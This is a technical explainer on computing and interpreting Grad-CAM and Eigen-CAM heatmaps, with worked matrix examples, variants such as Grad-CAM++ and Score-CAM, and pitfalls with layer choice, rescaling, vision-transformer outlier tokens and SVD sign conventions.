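# Detecting abnormal model attention with Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM heatmaps

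## What a heatmap shows and when attention counts as abnormal

Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM are methods for drawing a heatmap over an image that a neural network has processed. A heatmap is a grid of numbers, usually shown as a colour overlay from blue to red, and people read it as showing how much each region of the image mattered to the network's output. Both methods are named after an older technique, the class activation map (CAM). Engineers use the heatmaps to look for faults, such as a classifier that recognises an animal by the snow around it. In this field, "attention" means where the heatmap's values are high, and it is abnormal when those high values are in the wrong place or an unusual one.

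### From image to class score

A convolutional neural network processes an image in layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned numbers. The layer slides each filter across its input and records how strongly each position matches the filter's pattern. The resulting grid of responses is called a feature map, or channel. Filters in early layers respond to edges and colours. Later layers process the earlier feature maps, and their filters respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects. Most networks set negative responses to zero (an operation called ReLU) and shrink the grid along the way. VGG-16, an image classifier, turns a picture 224 pixels wide into 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells at its last convolutional layer.

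Each cell in a feature map still has a position, so the top-left cell gets its value from the top-left part of the image. Many networks then pass the feature maps to fully connected layers, where every output mixes all the cells together and the positions are lost. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore use the last convolutional layer, whose filters respond to the most meaningful patterns of any layer that still keeps positions. The resulting map is coarse because it has only one value per cell and cannot show finer detail (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026, *SVD-Fusion CAM*). In the mammograms that Jaheen (2026) studied in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, one Grad-CAM cell covered about 6 millimetres of breast.

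The network computes a number for each class, called the class score or logit. A final step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Heatmap methods usually explain the score rather than the probability, since the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" fell.

The gradient of a class score with respect to one cell of a feature map is the rate at which the score changes when that cell's value changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. If the gradient is positive, a slightly stronger response in that cell would raise the score. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all cells. Gradients describe only the effect of small changes, and a cell can have a large gradient even if it contributed little to the network's actual score.

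### The original class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that in one kind of network the class score already contains a map. The network they used averages each of its last feature maps down to a single number, a step called global average pooling, and then computes each class score as a weighted sum of those averages. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in a map, and $w^c_k$ for the learned weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. The score is

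$$S_c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\;\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The two sides differ only in the order of addition. On the left, the network averages over positions first and then weights the maps. On the right, the inner sum has one value for each position, and that inner sum is the class activation map:

$$M_c(i,j)=\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of four cells each:

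$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both average to 1. If the class "dog" has weights 2 and −1, its score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. Its map is

$$M_{\text{dog}}=2A^1-A^2=\begin{pmatrix}6&2\\-2&-2\end{pmatrix},$$

and the four cells average to 1, the score again. The evidence for "dog" sits in the top row, mostly on the left, while the bottom row counts against it. If "cat" has weights −1 and 1, its score is 0 and its map has −3 and −1 on top and 2 and 2 below. The same feature maps give a different picture for each class. Zhou and colleagues saw this in a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" lit up the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat part beneath.

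For this kind of network, the map shows exactly how much each cell contributes to the score. But the method requires the averaging step to come straight after the last convolutional layer, with a single layer of weights after it. Zhou and colleagues therefore had to rebuild the popular classifiers of the day. They cut off the final layers, added a new convolutional layer and the averaging step, and trained the result further on 1.3 million images. Most of the networks lost one or two percentage points of accuracy. The error rate of AlexNet, an older design, rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and it took two extra convolutional layers to bring it back down to 44.9%. Rebuilding also means that the map explains the modified network rather than the original one that someone wanted to inspect.

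In return, the classifier could locate objects without being trained on bounding boxes. On the ImageNet localisation test, which allows five guesses at an object's label and bounding box, the best such system failed on 37.1% of images, against 34.2% for a version of AlexNet that was trained with boxes. A finer grid seems to have improved localisation. GoogLeNet with a 7 by 7 grid failed on 49.3% of the validation images, and a rebuilt version with a 14 by 14 grid failed on 43.0%, although it was slightly worse at naming the objects.

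Grad-CAM removes the restriction on architecture by computing the weights from gradients. The small example suggests why this can work. Raising any one cell of $A^1$ by 1 raises that map's average by 0.25 and the dog score by 0.5, so the gradient in every cell is the weight, 2, divided by the number of cells, 4. Eigen-CAM extracts the dominant pattern in the feature maps, regardless of class, without using weights or gradients.

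### Attention weights are something else

"Attention" has another meaning in transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent vision models. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, the tokens exchange information, and the attention weights set how much each token receives from each of the others. Plotting these weights as a grid over the image produces a picture that looks just like a heatmap.

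*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 methods, cautions that a token can receive a high attention weight without being important for the final class, because information also travels along connections that bypass the attention step and through nonlinear operations after it. Attention weights are also not specific to a class, so in an image of a dog and a cat they are the same for both. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) tries to make attention maps class-specific by using gradients.

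The lack of a target class matters. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested heatmaps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The test hid image patches in the order each map ranked them and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell, with lower scores being better. Hiding patches at random scored 0.512, using the last layer's attention weights scored 0.407, and using Grad-CAM scored 0.336. Averaging the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, so that they no longer targeted any one class, worsened the score to 0.475, behind the plain attention weights. Much of Grad-CAM's lead apparently came from having a target class.

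Some systems combine the two ideas. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) monitors robots by weighting a transformer's attention by its influence on the robot's next action. The result is a heatmap in the sense used here.

### Three kinds of abnormal attention

No heatmap is abnormal on its own. An engineer has to compare it with something, and the right comparison depends on the fault.

The most familiar fault is a heatmap with its weight outside the object that should matter. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately built a bad classifier of huskies and wolves. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. When people saw ten of its predictions without explanations, more than a third trusted it, although two of the ten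 were wrong. The explanations they saw afterwards came from LIME, which perturbs the input and measures how the output changes, and not from a class activation map. Snow here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. The Grad-CAM paper reports another shortcut, in a classifier that separated doctors from nurses by face and hairstyle. To call such a map abnormal, someone must know where the weight belongs, either from a drawn outline or from looking at the picture.

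Often nobody can supply that outline. A network that steers a car, for example, has no single object to find. The practical approach is then to collect a reference set of heatmaps from normal operation and check whether a new heatmap differs from them. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) did this in a driving simulator in *ThirdEye*. In normal driving, the heat formed two clusters along the lane markings. A few seconds before the car left the road, much of it had spread to the background. Their heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which averages pixel-level gradients over noisy copies of the image, but the comparison works the same way with other heatmaps. It can't detect a fault that is also present in the reference set. The wolf classifier relies on snow in every wolf picture, so heat on the snow would look normal against a reference set built from its own heatmaps.

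The last kind of abnormal attention is focused on one small region that controls the output. An attacker can place an adversarial patch in the scene, which is a visible pattern that makes an ordinary model err, or tamper with the model beforehand so that it responds to a backdoor trigger. Concentrated heat does not prove either attack, since a dog's face should dominate the score for "dog". *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) therefore uses Grad-CAM only to find candidate regions, then pastes them onto other images. A malicious region usually produces the same output on those images, while a harmless region of that size rarely changes the output. The heatmap can also be too broad to identify an attack on its own. In one of the paper's face-recognition examples, the heat covered both the trigger and the person's real face.

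### Faithful maps and plausible maps

All these comparisons assume that the heatmap highlights the evidence the network used. A heatmap's faithfulness is how closely it reflects what the model used, and its plausibility is how closely it matches what a person expects the model to use. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They warned that confusing the two is dangerous, because an explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the worst case.

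A misleading heatmap can hide a fault. If the wolf classifier's map showed a neat red patch on the animal, the engineer would pass the model even if it had relied on something else. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) gives a similar example, in which the Grad-CAM map for "potted plant" suggests that the plant alone led to the prediction. The paper's alternative, HiResCAM, shows that other parts of the picture counted too. HiResCAM is proven to mark the locations used by networks that end in one fully connected layer. An engineer looking for faults wants a faithful map, which should look bad when the model is bad.

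Plausibility is straightforward to measure, because people can outline the dog or the tumour and calculate how much of the heat falls inside. Faithfulness has no such reference. As Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues observe, the evidence a model relies on is internal and may not match the outlined region, so a measure based on outlines gives a faithful map a low score whenever the classifier uses the surroundings. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as hiding the hot regions and checking how the classifier's output changes, but these also have weaknesses.

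### Faulty model or faulty map

A strange heatmap has at least two possible causes. The model may rely on the wrong features, or the method may highlight regions the model did not use. Draelos and Carin trace one source of the second problem to Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients.

Jaheen shows that telling the causes apart can take several tests. Jaheen ran three convolutional classifiers on 1,345 mammogram views containing a cancer, and the peak of the Grad-CAM map hit the lesion in 58% of the ordinary breasts but only 44% of the dense ones. Chance does not explain the gap, because a randomly placed peak would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts. Dense breasts more often had calcifications, clusters of tiny specks on which the maps did poorly, and adjusting for such differences between cases removed about half of the gap. A simple filter that marks spots standing out from their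 surroundings, with no classifier involved, also did worse in dense breasts, so the images themselves accounted for part of the gap. When Jaheen filled in the lesion with nearby tissue, the cancer score fell less in dense breasts. The classifiers had therefore relied less on the lesion in those breasts, and some of the heat outside it correctly reflected what they used.

A heatmap can also look normal when the model's prediction is wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, imperceptibly to humans, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and cat classes still highlighted the dog and the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as evidence that the method is robust, and it is robust at locating the animals. But anyone checking only those two maps would have found no sign of the error. The maps were for classes to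 which the model gave almost no probability, and the choice of target class determines what a Grad-CAM map can reveal.

Even for the right target class, a heatmap is only a partial explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that knowing which part of an image a network focuses on doesn't reveal what the network does with it. She illustrates this with a photograph of a husky and two nearly identical heatmaps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

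## Computing a Grad-CAM heatmap

Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from the feature maps of one layer and the gradients of one class score with respect to them. Both are available from any trained convolutional network, so there is no need to rebuild or retrain it. Computing a heatmap takes one forward pass and one partial backward pass. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) report in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* that a heatmap for VGG-16 took 0.021 seconds on their graphics card.

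### The procedure

The engineer chooses a target class $c$, whose score the heatmap will explain, and a target layer, usually the last convolutional one. The program runs the image through the network and stores the target layer's feature maps $A^k$. A backward pass then computes the gradient of the class score $S_c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map.

The program averages these gradients over the $Z$ positions in each feature map, which leaves one weight per map:

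$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

A positive weight means that slightly stronger responses in map $k$ would, on average, raise the class score. The program multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

This grid is the same size as the feature maps. To display it, the program enlarges it to the size of the image, rescales its values and colours them.

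Here is the calculation for two feature maps of four cells each, different from those in the previous section. Write $G^k$ for the gradients that belong to map $A^k$:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad G^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad G^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights are (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and (0 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −0.5. The weighted sum and the final map are

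$$0.5A^1-0.5A^2=\begin{pmatrix}3&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\; L^c=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Three quarters of the heat is in the top-left cell. The bottom-right cell also receives some, although its gradient in $A^1$ is negative, because Grad-CAM averages the gradients in $A^1$ into a single weight for the whole map. HiResCAM avoids this by using each cell's gradient separately.

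The two cells at −0.5 contain features that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they probably belong to other objects in the picture. They tested this on ImageNet by drawing bounding boxes from the maps. Using one crop of each image and the network's top prediction, the localisation error was 59.65% with negative values dropped and 74.98% with them kept. Taking the absolute value of each gradient lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%, but the maps looked worse. Most ImageNet pictures contain only one class of object, so this test rarely shows whether a map would mark the wrong one.

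An engineer can reverse the sign of the gradients to see the evidence against a class. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.5, and the map has 0.5 in the top-right and bottom-left cells and zero elsewhere. Selvaraju and colleagues call this map a counterfactual explanation because removing what is in the highlighted regions should raise the model's confidence in the class.

### Agreement with the original class activation map

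In the kind of network that the original class activation map requires, the score is a weighted sum of the feature maps' averages, so the gradient is the same in every cell of map $k$:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{w^c_k}{Z},\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \alpha^c_k=\frac{w^c_k}{Z}\quad\text{and}\quad \sum_k\alpha^c_kA^k=\frac{1}{Z}M_c.$$

Before it drops negative values, Grad-CAM therefore produces the original map divided by the number of cells. Rescaling the map then removes this constant factor. In the previous section's example, the map for "dog" has 1.5 and 0.5 in the top row and −0.5 in both cells below, a quarter of the original values.

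In other networks the gradient varies from cell to cell, and the weight is only an approximation. Selvaraju and colleagues describe it as a partial linearisation, which treats the layers above the target layer as if they responded in proportion to each feature map. The approximation had little effect on how accurately Grad-CAM located objects. With ten crops of each image, Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16 had a localisation error of 56.51% for the first guess, against 57.20% for the original CAM method on a rebuilt VGG-16. With five guesses the rebuilt network had a slightly lower error, 45.14% against 46.41%, but rebuilding it had raised its classification error by about three percentage points.

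### Which output to explain

Each class has its own gradients and so its own map, and each additional map requires another backward pass. For finding faults, the natural target is the class the model predicted, because the goal is to learn what caused that prediction.

Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph containing a dog until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, but the heatmap for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. This is possible because the map's weights depend on the gradient of the "boxer" score, which can remain even when the "airliner" score is far higher. Rescaling then gives the "boxer" map the same range of colours as the map of a class with a high probability.

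An automatic check therefore has to compute the heatmap for the predicted class, here "airliner", rather than for a fixed class or the correct label. Even that may not be enough, since Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps only for the animals, and the airliner map might have looked normal too.

The same thing happens without an attack. In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied their own variant of the method to a photograph that VGG-16 classified as a bull mastiff with 49.6% confidence. VGG-16 gave "tiger cat" only 0.2%, but the map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat.

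Maps for classes other than the predicted one help when investigating a known mistake. VGG-16 classified one photograph labeled "volcano" as "sandbar". The "sandbar" map highlighted the foreground, and the "volcano" map highlighted the volcano. The network had therefore responded to the volcano but scored another plausible reading of the scene higher. An engineer would treat this mistake differently from one where the network didn't respond to the volcano at all.

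The target can be any output whose gradient the program can compute, not only a class. It could be the log probability of a caption, or the steering angle in a network that steers a car. Selvaraju and colleagues also tested a model that answers questions about pictures by asking it what colour a fire hydrant was. The map covered the hydrant's red lower part for the answer "red" and its yellow cap for "yellow".

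Software can also differ in whether it explains the class score or the probability. The original method uses the score, but Lerma and Lucas found programs that use the probability instead, as they report in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022). The two can give different maps. If $P_c$ is the probability of class $c$, the rules of calculus give

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=P_c\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}-\sum_m P_m\frac{\partial S_m}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big).$$

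The sum subtracts the gradient of every class $m$ in proportion to its probability. In the altered photograph, nearly all the probability belongs to "airliner", so a probability-based map for "boxer" would show the difference between the boxer and airliner evidence, not the boxer evidence alone. Anyone comparing maps from two programs needs to know which quantity each one used.

### Which layer to use

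Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps at successive layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. The closer a layer was to the input, the less well its map marked the target object. In a 200-layer ResNet, which has shortcut connections around its layers, neighbouring layers gave similar maps except where the network shrank its grid, where the maps changed greatly. At the earlier grid sizes, the maps failed to locate the cat or the dog. A patch of fur or an edge is weak evidence of the class until later layers combine it with other patterns.

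A result from Fu and colleagues gives a mathematical reason to prefer late layers. They proved that in a network whose only nonlinear operation is ReLU, the class score at any layer splits into two parts:

$$S_c=\sum_k\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}A^k_{ij}+\varepsilon.$$

Grad-CAM builds its map from quantities in the sum. The remainder $\varepsilon$ comes from the biases, constants that later layers add regardless of the image. Fu and colleagues measured the remainder on 1,000 images. At the last layer with a spatial grid, it was small on average compared with the score in each of five standard classifiers. In early layers it was large, so a heatmap from an early layer leaves much of the score unexplained, even if it looks sharp.

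Choosing a layer still involves some trial and error. The description of the software library *Pytorch grad cam* lists a usual layer for each common architecture, and the library can average the maps from several layers for users who are unsure. When the map is used to test the model, it is safer to choose the layer beforehand. Someone who tries several layers and keeps the map that best matches the object is selecting for plausibility and may pass a faulty model.

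### Grid size, enlargement and rescaling

Each cell in VGG-16's 14 by 14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, while a cell in a 7 by 7 grid would cover 32 by 32. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to help train a network to outline objects, the network missed the thin frames of bicycles, and they suspected the coarse grid was the cause.

Enlarging the grid adds no information. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, blends the values of neighbouring cells. In the worked example, one of the two top cells has a value of 3 and the other has 0, so the point halfway between their centres gets 1.5. This blending also creates the smooth edge of a red patch on the finished overlay, so the exact position of that edge is not meaningful.

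A cell's value also depends on more of the image than the square beneath it, because each convolution combines values from neighbouring positions. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) disconnected the bottom nine rows of a 14 by 14 grid from the later layers of a VGG-style network. Those nine rows lie over the bottom 144 rows of pixels in the image, but only the bottom 54 rows of pixels lost all influence on the output. The other 90 could still affect it through the upper rows of the grid. Heat in one cell may therefore reflect something well outside that cell's square.

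Selvaraju and colleagues also describe Guided Grad-CAM, which produces a sharper picture by multiplying the enlarged heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation, a pixel-level gradient method. The result shows details such as the stripes on a cat. These details need cautious reading, because guided backpropagation alone gives nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog". The highlighted region is specific to the class, but the fine texture inside it mostly isn't.

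Rescaling causes a less visible loss, because it hides how strong the evidence was. Most programs scale each map so that its highest value becomes 1. The map from the worked example then has 1 in the top-left cell and 0.33 in the bottom-right. A map with 0.03 and 0.01 in those cells would produce the same picture, although the evidence was a hundred times weaker. If no cell has a positive value, the map is zero everywhere and there is nothing to rescale.

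Some programs also subtract the lowest value first, which can change the pattern. Suppose a map has 3 in one cell and 2 in each of the other three. After subtraction and rescaling, the first cell has 1 and the rest have 0, so broadly spread heat looks like a single hot spot. This can cause false alarms in a search for adversarial patches, where a small hot spot is the warning sign.

Selvaraju and colleagues used the unscaled maximum to judge whether a class was present in a picture. They computed a map for each of a network's top five predicted classes and rejected a class if its map's highest value fell below a threshold. They counted a hit if a rejected class was absent from the picture or if the map's highest point lay on an object of the right class. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for an older method that passes relevance backwards through the network. The maximum therefore seems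 to carry some information about whether the object is present. A monitoring system should store the unscaled grid with the target class and its score, and rescale only for display.

### Variants

Grad-CAM is the most cited method of its family. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (Omae and Takahashi, 2025) reports about 31,000 citations for it as of July 2025, compared with 3,700 for Grad-CAM++ and 1,400 for Score-CAM. Most variants keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change only the weights.

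Grad-CAM++ is meant for pictures with several objects of one class. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues illustrate Grad-CAM's problem with such pictures in *Grad-CAM++* (2017), using three 80-cell feature maps that respond to 15, 4 and 2 cells of the target. If the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller areas fade from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ sets negative gradients to zero and replaces the plain average with a weighted sum that has a separate coefficient for each cell. It took 0.022 seconds per image in the test by Fu and colleagues, practically the same as Grad-CAM.

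The coefficients in Grad-CAM++ have very little effect. In one VGG-16 example, Lerma and Lucas found that nearly all of them lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and rescaling the heatmap removes any constant factor. Grad-CAM++ is therefore almost the same as Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero. This makes it less useful for finding faults, because negative gradients help to separate one class from another. Fu and colleagues showed five people detailed versions of the maps for 100 pictures that each contained two classes of object, and asked which class the maps highlighted. The answers were correct about 71% of the time for Grad-CAM and 31% for Grad-CAM++.

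Fu and colleagues' XGrad-CAM averages the gradients but gives more weight to cells with stronger responses. In the worked example, the weight of $A^1$ is (6 × 1 + 2 × (−1))/8 = 0.5 as before, and that of $A^2$ is −1 instead of −0.5. The heatmap is the same after the negative values are removed. The difference on real images was modest. Hiding the part of each image under the hottest fifth of its map lowered VGG-16's confidence by an average of 49.1% with XGrad-CAM and 46.9% with Grad-CAM. Both methods took 0.021 seconds.

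*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) finds the weights without gradients. The program sets one feature map at a time to zero and measures how far the class score falls. This captures the effect of removing a feature completely, whereas a gradient describes only the effect of a slight change. But the program must run the later layers once for every feature map, and a heatmap took 0.735 seconds, 35 times as long as with Grad-CAM. Fu and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM give the same result at the last convolutional layer in networks with average pooling before the final layer, so the extra time doesn't improve the heatmap there.

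Score-CAM enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask on the image and runs the network on what remains visible. The feature map's weight depends on the target class's score for the masked image. Wang and colleagues were responding to problems with Grad-CAM's weights. In a dog photograph, for example, they compared three feature maps, and the one with the largest Grad-CAM weight raised the score least when used as a mask. Score-CAM needs a forward pass for each feature map, or 512 for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. The heatmap also depends on how the scores are converted to weights. With raw class scores, a heatmap for "cat" also covered the dog, and the two separated only after a softmax step.

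LayerCAM drops the single weight per feature map. According to *An Open API Architecture to Discover the Trustworthy Explanation of Cloud AI* (2024), it multiplies the response at each position by the positive part of the gradient there. In the worked example, this leaves 6 in the top-left cell and zero in the rest, because the bottom-right gradient is negative. LayerCAM needs the same two passes as Grad-CAM. Omae and Takahashi say it is meant to give usable maps at earlier layers, where the grid is finer.

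### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps in its later layers, but its patches form a grid that can be used instead. A typical model has 14 by 14 patch tokens of 192 numbers each, plus a class token, which gathers information for the final classification. To apply Grad-CAM, the program removes the class token and arranges the 196 patch tokens in their original positions. The first number of every token forms one 14 by 14 feature map, the second number forms another, and so on, giving 192 maps to which the same formulas apply.

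In many vision transformers, Grad-CAM produces a blank heatmap at the last layer, the usual choice in a convolutional network. These models classify the image from the class token alone, so after the last attention step the patch tokens can no longer affect the class score and their gradients are zero. The documentation of another library, MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, advises against using the last layer for this reason. Engineers usually take the tokens at the start of the last block, just before its attention step, where the patches can still pass information to the class token. Swin, a transformer without a class token, does not have this problem, and its last block provides a 7 by 7 grid.

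Even with a suitable layer, the results vary. Cheng and colleagues (2025) show examples in which Grad-CAM misses the target object in a vision transformer, which they link to using the class token alone for classification. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, by contrast, Grad-CAM ranked the important patches better than the attention weights did. There are also methods designed for vision transformers, such as *LeGrad*, which computes gradients with respect to the attention weights in each layer and combines them across layers.

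Some vision transformers can also put heat in the wrong place because a few of their patch tokens develop a very large norm, which is the square root of the sum of a token's squared values. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) summarises the original findings for a large version of DINOv2, an image model, in which tokens with a norm above 150 counted as outliers. They tended to appear in the background, on patches that looked like their neighbours. Researchers found that the outliers were less useful than ordinary tokens for predicting their position and reconstructing their patch of the image, but more useful for identifying what the whole image showed.

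The proposed explanation is that a large model uses patches with redundant content as working space. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which reassesses this work, lists that explanation among the original claims, along with the claim that the outliers arise in models with more than 300 million parameters. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) used 1,000 ImageNet images to trace where the outliers form. They appeared after the steps that process each token separately, before the attention weights began to concentrate on them. Fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on the outlier patches.

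In Grad-CAM, this means a heatmap cell may not reflect the image content at its position. The heatmap multiplies the gradient weights by the token's values, so a token with very large values can produce a bright spot over empty sky. If that spot is ten times as strong as the heat on the object, rescaling reduces the object to a tenth of full brightness. The class score may depend on the token because the token holds information about the whole image. The bright spot therefore doesn't show that the model relied on the sky, but an engineer could easily mistake it for a shortcut.

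One remedy is to train the model with registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch, where the network can store such information instead. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that outliers appeared in the sky and other plain areas when its developers scaled the model to 7 billion parameters, and that four registers eliminated them, while a change to the attention mechanism removed only some. The program that draws the heatmap must leave the registers out of the grid, as it does the class token. For a model without registers, an engineer can plot the norm of each patch token beside the heatmap. If the heatmap highlights a background patch that is also an outlier, covering that part of the image and rerunning the model is a better test than the heatmap of whether its content mattered.

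## Computing an Eigen-CAM heatmap

Eigen-CAM computes a heatmap using only the feature maps of one layer, the target layer. Muhammad and Yeasin (2020) proposed it as a simpler alternative to Grad-CAM that needs no backward pass or target class. The heatmap shows the dominant pattern in those feature maps. It can't show what later layers do with that pattern, because the computation stops at the target layer.

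### Principal components

At the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each of the 196 grid positions has 512 numbers, one from each filter. Principal component analysis reduces these to a few numbers per position. If there were only two feature maps, each position could be plotted as a point, with its response in one map as the horizontal coordinate and its response in the other as the vertical coordinate. The first principal direction is the line through the origin that gives the largest sum of the points' squared coordinates along it. Each point's coordinate along this line, called its projection, replaces its two original numbers with one. Statisticians usually subtract each map's average first, so that the line passes through the middle of the points.

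A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition (SVD), finds all the principal directions at once. It writes a table as a sum of simple tables, in order of importance. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* describes the sum of the first few as the best approximation of the original table. For feature maps, the first component is the grid whose multiples best approximate the individual maps.

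### The procedure

The program runs the image through the network and stores the feature maps $A^k$ of the target layer, usually the last convolutional one. It arranges them in a matrix $O$ with one row per position and one column per feature map, and decomposes it:

$$O=U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ are the principal directions, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure the strength of each component. The program then projects every row onto the first column of $V$, written $v_1$:

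$$L=Ov_1,\qquad\text{or, cell by cell,}\qquad L_{ij}=\sum_k v_{1k}A^k_{ij}.$$

The program reshapes $L$ into a grid to form the heatmap, then enlarges and rescales it for display. Like a Grad-CAM heatmap, an Eigen-CAM heatmap is a weighted sum of feature maps, but its weights come from the feature maps themselves.

Some programs use the first column of $U$ instead, as Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) do in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*. That column is $L$ divided by the first singular value, which leaves the displayed picture the same but removes the overall strength of the pattern.

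For the two feature maps in the Grad-CAM example, the calculation is short:

$$O=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&1\\0&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad O^{\top}O=\begin{pmatrix}40&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal of the second matrix contains each feature map's sum of squares, and the zeros mean that the two maps never respond at the same position. Since 40 is larger than 2, the first direction is (1, 0). The projections are 6, 0, 0 and 2, which give the heatmap

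$$L=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This pattern accounts for 40 of the 42 units of squared response. After rescaling, it is identical to the Grad-CAM map from the previous section.

The agreement depends on $A^1$ having the larger numbers. If every value in $A^2$ were ten times as large, its squares would total 200, the first direction would be (0, 1), and the heat would move to the other two cells. Dividing the next layer's weights for $A^2$ by ten would then keep every class score the same. The Grad-CAM map would not change either, because the gradients would shrink as much as the responses grew. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have completely different Eigen-CAM maps.

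Because of the same sensitivity, a few outlier tokens can determine the whole map in a vision transformer. A token with ten times the norm of the others adds as much to the sum of squares as a hundred ordinary tokens.

Eigen-CAM skips the backward pass but can still be slower than Grad-CAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured 4.0 seconds per image for Eigen-CAM and 0.9 for Grad-CAM. Their program worked on a large channel-by-channel matrix, and they note that decomposing $O$ directly would take less computation. Eshghi and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM and closely related methods as the fastest and most convenient tools for a first diagnosis.

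### The arbitrary sign

If $v_1$ is a first principal direction, so is $-v_1$, because both give the same squared projections. Which one an SVD routine returns depends on its internal conventions. In the example, the opposite sign would change the map's values to −6 and −2, and a program that sets negative values to zero would display an empty map.

A map with the wrong sign is easy to correct if the responses come from after a ReLU. They are then all zero or positive, so the map's values normally all have the same sign, and the program can flip the map if they are negative. Muhammad and Yeasin's formula has no rule for the sign and does not subtract averages.

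The widely used Pytorch grad cam library subtracts each feature map's average before the SVD. The image-analysis toolkit AiTLAS includes a copy of this code, with a comment giving the reason: "Otherwise the image returned is negative."

This step, called centring, changes the heatmap. The averages in the example are 2 and 0.5, so the rows become (4, −0.5), (−2, 0.5), (−2, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). The first direction is now about (0.99, −0.17), and the map is

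$$\begin{pmatrix}4.03&-2.06\\-2.06&0.08\end{pmatrix}.$$

After the program removes the negative values and rescales the rest, the bottom-right cell has a value of 0.02 instead of 0.33. The value is this low because the cell's response in $A^1$ equals that map's average.

Centring does not determine the sign either, and it makes a wrong sign harder to notice. A centred map averages to zero, so it has both positive and negative cells. With the opposite sign, the library would keep the top-right and bottom-left cells, where $A^1$ has no response, and the result would still look like an ordinary heatmap.

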